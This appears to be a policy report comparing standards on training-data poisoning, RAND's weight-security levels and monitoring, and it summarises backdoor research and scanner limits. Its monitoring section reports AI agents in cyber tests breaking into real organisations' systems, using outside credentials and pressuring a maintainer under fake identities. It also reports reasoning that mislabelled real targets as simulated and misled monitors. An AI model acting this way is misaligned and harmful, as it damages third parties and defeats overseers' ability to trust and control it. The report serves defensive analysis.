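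Many duties about data mainly concern quality and privacy. In its due diligence guidance, the OECD suggests reviews to find incorrect labels and unrepresentative data, and says developers should monitor any pre-trained model they build on. It mentions poisoning as a risk that data protection impact assessments take into account. Those assessments are meant to protect people whose personal data a company handles, so a team that trains a model on readings from factory machines may never do one.

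Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk systems, has a similar emphasis. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, know where it came from, and examine it for bias. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its purpose. A planted record is arguably an error, but deliberate manipulation falls more clearly under Article 15, which requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. A provider could therefore present a thorough bias audit under Article 10 without any evidence of the measures Article 15 requires. Neither article applies yet, and neither covers a general-purpose model that is not part of a high-risk system.

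Chinese standards concentrate on prohibited content. Three recommended national standards for generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025, covering services in general, training data, and data labelling (annotation). An earlier technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003 (2024), sets numerical tests. Reviewers must read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96% must pass. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass. If illegal or harmful material makes up more than 5% of a source, the provider may not use that source.

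TC260-003 also requires providers to train and test the people who label data, and it bars anyone from both labeling and reviewing in the same task. A reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model safer. These rules mainly concern label quality, but they also make it harder for one dishonest annotator to tamper with the data.

### Records of origin and proof of integrity

The OECD uses "traceability" to mean keeping a record of where data, code and other elements came from, and calls this essential for auditing a system. Companies could document their data sources, collection and processing "where relevant and feasible". They do not have to disclose the datasets themselves unless a law requires it.

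ETSI EN 304 223 is firmer, requiring developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it. It only recommends recording the web address and the date and time of collection, even though those details would let developers check whether a reported poisoning attack had reached their data. A developer that wrote "public web crawl, spring 2025" could claim to have met the requirement but would struggle to find a particular poisoned page in its data.

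Even a complete entry, with an address and a date, does not show whether someone had altered the page before the developer copied it. ETSI therefore also requires developers to check and sanitise their data, taking account of how much access they have to it. The standard gives no method or pass mark for this, and its requirement to publish hashes covers model components, not datasets.

The most detailed advice on tampering is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cyber agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages these organisations to review it.

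NSA and partners recommend a chain of checks:

1. Before storing a dataset, look for malicious or inaccurate material as far as possible, and sign the dataset digitally.
2. Keep the data in a signed database to which staff can add entries but whose existing entries they cannot change. Whoever revises the data signs the new version.
3. Check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

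An inspector could test every link in this chain. But a signature, like a published model hash, reveals only changes made after it was created, so it would not expose records that a contractor had planted before the company received the dataset.

Developers can close that gap further for some datasets than for others. Some large collections are lists of links, and the content behind a link can change after the curator has approved it. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker could often exploit this for about $1,000. Curators can defend against it by publishing a hash of each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. Wikipedia's volunteers could review edits before the site publishes its regular snapshots, although they might miss subtle changes.

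A raw crawl of the web has no trusted curator and no approved version to compare it with. NSA and its partners advise organisations that cannot check such data properly to avoid using it until better infrastructure exists. They call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. Developers of large language models rely heavily on scraped text, so the strongest checks are hardest to apply to some of the data that most needs checking.

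The agencies also suggest that buyers demand a formal certificate from dataset and model suppliers stating that the product is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

| Text | Quality and privacy | Record of origin | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD due diligence guidance | Reviews of labels and representativeness; privacy-preserving methods | Sources, collection and processing, where relevant and feasible | Poisoning is a risk to assess |
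| NSA and partners | Quality control, removal of duplicates, checks for drift | Signed record of origins and changes | Hashes, signatures, filtering, certificates |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Checks and sanitisation | Required for public data; address and date recommended | The same checks, plus protection from unauthorised access |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Relevant, representative, as free of errors as possible | Origin and collection process | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate |
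| China, TC260-003 | Samples checked for illegal or harmful content | Licences, contracts and collection records | Some protection from separating annotators and reviewers |

### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They used more text for the larger models, as is normal, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

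The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents, but 250 worked at every model size, so the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. This is relevant to companies that fine-tune a model on data from outside contractors.

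The figure of 250 may not apply directly to a commercial chatbot. Leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is simple to teach, and more complicated behaviours might need more documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

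*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study led from Carnegie Mellon University, fills part of that gap. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models standard assistant training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the models produce gibberish, another made them reveal the text of a prompt, and the third made them favour a chosen product or false claim. Safety training overwrote the fourth attack, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests.

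The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the poisoned portion was one million tokens. The 250 documents in the later study contained about 420,000 tokens. At least for this simple attack, the two results are therefore much closer than "0.1%" and "250 documents" suggest. But the models in the earlier study received only about 5% of the training of the full model they imitated, so their results don't show what would happen in a complete commercial run.

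### What this means for sampling

The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there would have been about 155 million documents, with one in every 620,000 poisoned. A random sample of 4,000, the minimum for human reviewers under TC260-003, would have about a 0.6% chance of including a poisoned document.

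An inspector would need to sample about 1.2% of the documents, or almost 1.9 million, to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. If *f* is the share sampled, the chance of missing all 250 is roughly (1 − *f*)^250, which is just under 5% when *f* is 0.012. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 15 years of full-time work to read the sample, and might not recognise a poisoned document in it.

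Software can check far more of the data. A check of 10% would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents and would almost never miss them all, but the software would still have to detect the poison. Even if it did, the dataset could pass, because TC260-003's software check allows 2% bad material, about 12,000 times the poisoned share in the study. The test is reasonable for keeping prohibited content rare, but it cannot show that a dataset contains no poison.

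Zhang and colleagues think a filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish attack, so a developer with good filters could perhaps have stopped the attack in the 250-document study. But they expect attacks written in ordinary English, such as those promoting a product, to get past most filters, and they consider it virtually impossible for people to check every document.

The findings also cast doubt on advice from NSA and partners to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. The agencies published this advice in May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues reported that much larger amounts of clean data had not diluted the attack. Training on clean data after the poisoning may still help, but a regulator should not accept the size of a dataset as evidence that it is safe.

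The agencies also say that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This distinction may help detect crude sabotage, but a backdoor need not change performance until someone uses the trigger. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to write gibberish in response to a trigger, and in their tests these models were indistinguishable from clean ones when the trigger was absent.

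### Scanning the finished model

If nobody can confirm that the training data has not been tampered with, a regulator might prefer to examine the model. Microsoft has developed a scanner, "Trigger in the Haystack", that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a significant advance. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code. It offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

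A later experiment suggests that this limit matters. Microsoft's scanner relies on a backdoored model revealing traces of its poisoned training data when it writes freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of that assumption on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This was a hard case for the scanner because the trigger involved an obsessive way of writing, not a fixed phrase. The experiment also covered only one backdoor and did not test the complete scanner.

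Other researchers have tried to detect when a model is about to misbehave, which does not require finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, on models built for such experiments, their detectors scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The detectors might do worse on other model families or against a backdoor trained to evade them.

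For now, a regulator could rely on the result of a backdoor scan only when the scanner finds a trigger, because anyone can then enter the trigger and see what the model does. If it finds nothing, the model may still have a backdoor of a kind the scanner misses.

### What a regulator could verify today

A regulator with access to a developer's records could already compare a sample of source records with the stored data, recompute hashes, verify signatures and see who was able to change the files. It could also confirm that annotators did not review their own work. For models released by others, it could ask for the results of the evaluations that ETSI requires developers and operators to rerun before use.

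A regulator could test whether a developer's records are useful by giving the developer a web address and a date, then asking whether that page is in its data and which models trained on it. A developer that had recorded the details ETSI recommends could answer the first question. The "AI bill of materials" in India's audit guidelines would help with the second, because it links each system to its datasets and models.

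Good records of this kind help a developer respond to a poisoned public web page, though they can't prevent the poisoning. Once researchers discover the page, the developer can remove it from the training data and work out which models to retrain or withdraw. Hashes and signatures can also expose tampering by an insider or contractor that happens after the developer has obtained the data.

No regulator can currently verify that a web-scale dataset contains no poisoned data or that a third-party model has no backdoor. Article 15 requires "measures", so an authority can assess whether a provider's precautions were appropriate to the risk, even if an attack succeeded. Because clean data cannot be verified, it would be unreasonable to read the article as a guarantee of it.

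Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into their own large training runs, at different rates, and see which survive. This would show whether results from small models hold for commercial ones. It would also provide realistic models for testing scanners, particularly if an independent laboratory chose the triggers and kept them secret. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* also calls for more practical ways to recover from a suspected attack.

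Filters need the same kind of test. NSA and partners would like developers to provide evidence that their filters work, and planting documents and measuring how many the filter catches would supply it. An imperfect filter could still be worth requiring. In the 2025 study 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have left too few. An attacker who expected the filter could plant more, but would need about 2,500 to get 250 past a filter that caught 90%. A regulator could set a minimum catch rate on that basis and raise it as filters improved.

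## How strongly model weights must be protected

The OECD's due diligence guidance lists "securing model weights" as an example of good practice but doesn't specify who might try to steal them. A developer could meet that description by defending its weights against a curious intern or against a foreign intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attack a system should withstand.

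### RAND's five levels

RAND concentrated on weights because stealing them saves a thief most of the cost of a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize, because the files for a leading model take up terabytes and a large transfer is easier to notice.

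| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Typical attackers | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual hackers, or capable groups making little effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Two |
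| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states | Eight |

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to decide which defences belonged at each level. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and the experts helped score how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level where the attack it was meant to stop scored above 1, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably feasible only for states, so a company that planned only for criminals might never consider them.

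SL5 restricts stored weights far more than SL3 does. At SL3, the weights may be stored on a secure cloud network, and researchers work with them through software designed to make copying difficult. At SL5, any weights not being used to serve customers are kept on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room.

From SL4 upwards, hardware also limits how fast data can leave. If the hardware let out 100 kilobytes a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. An intruder who had taken over the computer might switch off a software limit, but would find a hardware limit much harder to remove.

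RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND described its lists as a starting point for security teams, so companies cannot be certified against them.

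### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly dealt with SL5, the top of the scale. An essay that RAND report authors wrote for the think tank IFP proposed a national "sprint" to SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026.

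The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of what is public, and who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It places AI development on a network with no external connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives.

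The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as suitable buildings and chips. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is not asking them to run every model at SL5.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind models. It identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how and proposes another five levels. Some insights can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. A developer could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose much of what a competitor would need to build a similar model.

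### Where the other texts fall on the scale

Most of the official texts don't specify an attacker's abilities, so any placement on RAND's scale is approximate.

| Text | Attackers it names | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| OECD due diligence guidance | None for weights; insiders in a separate item | Too general to place |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Insiders | SL3 for insiders; too general on outsiders |
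| ETSI EN 304 223 | None for weights | Too general to place |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | About SL3, or higher if the provider expects states |
| California, SB 53 | Insiders and outsiders of unstated ability | Too general to place |

ETSI EN 304 223 requires "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. For a leading model, that might well mean RAND's SL3 or higher, but an assessor could not derive a level from the phrase. The standard's other provisions don't guarantee even SL1 or SL2, so a company could conform to the standard and still fall short of those levels. RAND's list for SL2 includes mandatory external security reviews, whereas ETSI only recommends independent testers. RAND also expects some encryption of weights at SL1, and none of ETSI's provisions mentions encryption.

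The EU Code of Practice comes closest to RAND's method, because signatories must name attackers in their "Security Goal". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers. Including insiders suggests SL3, because RAND leaves them out of SL2. But "non-state" outsiders could range from hobbyists to criminal syndicates, and each provider decides whether it expects an attack by a state. The developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to persuade the Commission that it expects no such attack.

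The Code also contains measures against insiders. Signatories run background checks on people who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They also isolate models to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's control. RAND did not include such a model among its classes of attacker in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues now treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, though their first draft contains no measures specifically against one.

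California's SB 53 mentions insiders and outsiders in its clause on unreleased weights but does not specify how capable they might be. Since large developers must follow their own published frameworks, a developer that promised SL3 in its framework would have to meet it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, which suggests that a developer could write one framework for both. If that framework included the developer's EU Security Goal, California could enforce the commitment to protect against the attackers named in it.

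### Whether to defend against states

People who want protection against states start with what a thief could do with stolen weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued in a talk that a thief could strip out a model's safety training and that the developer would lose all control over who used it (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The Task Force's main concern is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company's model might be worth more for its research inside the company than for the revenue from selling access. A state would then have a strong incentive to steal the model, or to sabotage a rival's.

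Supporters also argue that waiting for clear evidence of danger would leave too little time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted one or two leaks of leading models, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The two accounts probably differ because a leak is not always a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That secrecy also makes it hard for supporters of SL5 to show how often states try to steal weights, or how often they succeed.

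The main argument against SL5 is the burden it would place on AI companies, and some of the best evidence of that burden comes from people who want SL5. Thiergart said that the strict separation of information typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She argued that government clearances are too slow for an industry that relies heavily on foreign staff, and that few engineers would agree to live next to a data centre in the desert. She also left open whether a company could continue serving customers at SL5. The Task Force concedes in its draft that the limit on data leaving an enclave might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

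RAND's experts also disagreed about the burden of protecting weights. Some said weights could not be secure unless a company restricted access to at most a few dozen people, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Similarly, some considered limits on data leaving the system very useful and not very burdensome, but others expected them to cause severe disruption without stopping attackers.

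Supporters reply that better tools reduce the conflict between security and research. A researcher who can run experiments through a restricted interface may not need to copy the weights. The strictest rules would also apply only to models that a company designates as needing them. This answers the objection only in part, because those would be the models researchers most wanted to use. Cost is a good reason not to run every current model at SL5, but a much weaker reason to build the next data centre in a way that rules SL5 out, because a company that later wanted SL5 would need years to reach it.

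### What remains to protect when the weights are public

Another objection is that the dispute is moot for open-weight models. RAND accepts that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has made it public. SB 53 likewise covers only unreleased weights. But a developer that plans to publish a model still has reason to protect the weights until then, because a thief could release them before the developer had finished testing the model, or alter the files.

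A broader version of the objection is that closed models need less protection if rivals publish comparable ones. Thiergart responds that sabotage would still be a threat. If two countries were level in AI research, neither would gain much by copying the other's weights, but either could gain by secretly corrupting the other's model or training data. Her argument shows why a model's integrity can matter even when its secrecy no longer does, but it is about rivalry between states, so it matters less for a company whose model nobody has much reason to sabotage.

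For open-weight models, integrity and provenance become the main concerns. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* warns that a few poisoned public documents could affect many models and the modified versions built from them, without the attacker entering a developer's systems. The hashes that ETSI requires reveal only tampering that happens after they are computed. Another ETSI provision requires an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add other controls and share the documentation with users. This shifts some of the work to the operator, since the original developer may have no contract with it.

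The use of a model can sometimes still be controlled after its weights are made public. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on countries' dependence on foreign AI, cites a letter arguing that most people will reach the largest open models through cloud companies. For example, Moonshot recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 AI chips, which most people don't have. Cloud companies can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. These controls would deter casual misuse, but a state or a rich criminal group could obtain the chips and run the model without the controls.

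The same article advises countries that rely on open models to keep their own lawful copies, because governments may restrict access later. A country that did so would need to store the published hashes separately from the weights, so that an intruder could not replace both.

### What developers say about their own level

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which matches SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. These commitments are goals, and the report warns that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

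*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge, based on RAND's work, to adopt controls that would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The developer was apparently aiming for SL3 first and something higher later. The pledge set no date for the higher goal and applied only if the company first found that its models had certain dangerous abilities. The evaluators gave the company no credit for measurable containment thresholds because it had none. They assessed its written promises, so a good score would not have shown that its servers were secure.

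In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Her estimate is informed by her security work with these companies, but she said that none of this was publicly stated and did not present it as an audit. It is also more than a year old. The Task Force thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing to its 2026 draft, but says that being named does not imply endorsement. Their contributions are not evidence that either company has reached a particular level.

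ASIS International reports that signatories to the EU Code commit to regular independent external reviews of their security, which could lead to better evidence. A reviewer could assess a company's defences against the attackers named in its Security Goal. The public would learn the result only if the company or the Commission published it.

### What would settle the matter

Outside tests would show whether developers reach the levels they aim for. RAND's list for SL4 includes repeated attempts to extract the weights. A developer could put a dummy file as large as a real model behind its normal defences and give an outside team several months to steal it. To test for SL3, the team could start with an ordinary employee's account. The developer could publish the team's size, budget and starting access, and whether it stole the file, without revealing the methods. Stopping such a team would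 still be weak evidence that a developer meets SL5, because no private team could match the attacker Thiergart and colleagues describe. A national intelligence agency could run a more realistic test.

To help settle the dispute over how much the draft SL5 rules would slow research, a company could have one research group work under them for six months and compare its progress with that of a similar group under ordinary rules. The burden also depends on questions the Task Force has left open. If engineers could secure long-distance links against states, companies might not need to carry data between sites on drives. The Task Force also doubts whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

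Better hardware could bring the two sides closer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware that would enforce weight protection and leave far fewer ways to attack the weights. Chips that kept weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, and could prove which code they were running, would let staff use a model without being able to copy it. They could also give an outside inspector evidence beyond the company's own account. Current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on a separate processor for some of these protections, and the security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

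RAND deliberately left open which models need SL3 and which need SL5, because the answer depends on how much harm a stolen model could do and how much risk a society will accept. None of this evidence would settle that question. Regulators could tie security levels to capabilities, for instance by requiring SL3 for any model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks and a higher level for one that can automate AI research.

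## What must be monitored in testing and in use

Security measures can fail without anyone noticing, so most of the texts also cover monitoring. Operators log what a system and its users do, check whether the system's performance is changing, look for signs of attack, and collect users' reports of faults. With AI agents, they also have to monitor the model's actions, because an agent can do damage even when no one is attacking it.

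For a recruitment tool, the logs would show which CVs it scored and who changed its settings. A sudden rise in scores might indicate a change in performance, and fifty CVs with the same hidden sentence would suggest an attack. If the tool can also send emails and search the web, the employer needs to know whom it emailed and which sites it opened.

### Who keeps which records

The OECD's list of security measures includes several kinds of monitoring but does not specify which records a company should keep or for how long.

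ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents, fix vulnerabilities and show that they comply. Developers must keep an audit trail that covers the operation of models, datasets and prompts. ETSI only recommends analysing the logs, tracking performance and monitoring a model's internal states, the values it computes as it works. It sets no retention period, but recommends that developers include one in their documentation.

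The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

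Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. A single employer might see only a few hundred scores, while the provider could compare results from many employers and notice a pattern.

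| Text | What to record or watch | Who does it | How long to keep the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD list | Behaviour, performance, drift, user feedback | The company decides | No period |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | System and user actions; audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Operators keep the logs, developers the audit trail | No period |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | The provider builds in the logging | At least six months, under Article 19, for logs the provider controls |
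| AI Act, Article 26 | The system's operation | The deployer | At least six months for logs the deployer controls |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance and continued compliance | The provider | Collection lasts for the system's lifetime |

Whichever company hosts the recruitment tool, the provider or the employer, will probably control most of the logs. The six-month minimum is close to the 180 days that India's CERT-In requires, but other laws, especially on data protection, can change the AI Act's minimum. These AI Act duties will take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

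### What happened during two sets of tests

Monitoring duties written for products depend partly on users noticing problems. A test has no ordinary users, and the people affected by a failure may not know the test exists.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills in exercises where they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The exercises should have had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the environment had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open.

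In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, which involved a company's internet-facing application, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

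The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day it had found all three incidents in its own records, where the evidence had been for up to three months. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Even that search, which covered 141,006 test runs, missed a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model read, wrote and did. In August, while preparing transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered that another model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

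The January case shows that a six-month retention rule can be too short. A company that deleted its records as soon as the six months were up could have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its problem much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

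Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use because the conditions were permissive, and most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

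The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. General security monitoring raised the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier.

### What a monitor has to look at

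AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet, but Anthropic believed that its models could not. A company that thinks a connection is closed has little reason to watch it, so testers should monitor network traffic whether or not the test plan allows internet access. They would also have time to act on an alarm, because each of the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

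Monitoring also requires rules on what is forbidden. Software can flag a connection to an outside company as out of scope only if someone has defined the scope. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people.

It is also hard to decide how far to trust what a model writes about its own actions. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which treated the real systems as part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards the simulation explanation despite considerable evidence against it. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

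When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the same reasoning misled one type, which reads a model's reasoning after a run. It concluded that the environment was simulated and missed the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but Anthropic ran these tests itself, on incidents it already knew about, and the monitors might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

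Monitoring internal states, as ETSI recommends, might eventually provide a way to check what models write, but results so far are tentative. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity only weakly suggested that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. A requirement to log actions and network connections is therefore easier to justify today than one that relies on interpreting a model's reasoning.

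### Guidance on agents and on testing them

The cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) had published joint advice on AI agents before these disclosures. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition is *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). It is meant to help governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure to design, develop, deploy and operate agents based on large language models. It covers agents' own behaviour as well as attacks on them.

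The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should fit agents into their existing security arrangements and maintain visibility of what the agents do. They should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. The agencies note that some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a job. A log of only the original agent's actions would then be incomplete.

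The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cybersecurity agency, recommends continuously monitoring AI agents' behaviour, decisions and use of tools, keeping comprehensive logs, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. ASD wants organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as they gain confidence in it.

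Advice to stick to low-risk tasks does not help people who test how well a model can hack. ASD's annual threat report, released in October 2026, named model testing as a source of new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. On 12 November the agency published *Securing AI testing environments*, which is for organisations that test AI models and agents for cyber capabilities or for use in cyber defence.

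The Australian guidance focuses on higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in production, and is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests. Under the guidance, organisations should work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its access, limit its permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. They should also test their emergency shutdown procedures and apply the lessons of earlier incidents. The guidance includes monitoring in the "testing harness", the controls and supporting systems around a test.

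ASD also warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's later experiments, which reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, support this advice. Clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7, the model in the database case, much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Closing the internet connection would have helped in every case, while clearer instructions would probably have helped in some.

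Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, called for real-time oversight and said detection after an incident would not be enough, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and now requires staff to justify internet access. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these changes and the remaining work.

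### Whether the law reaches a test

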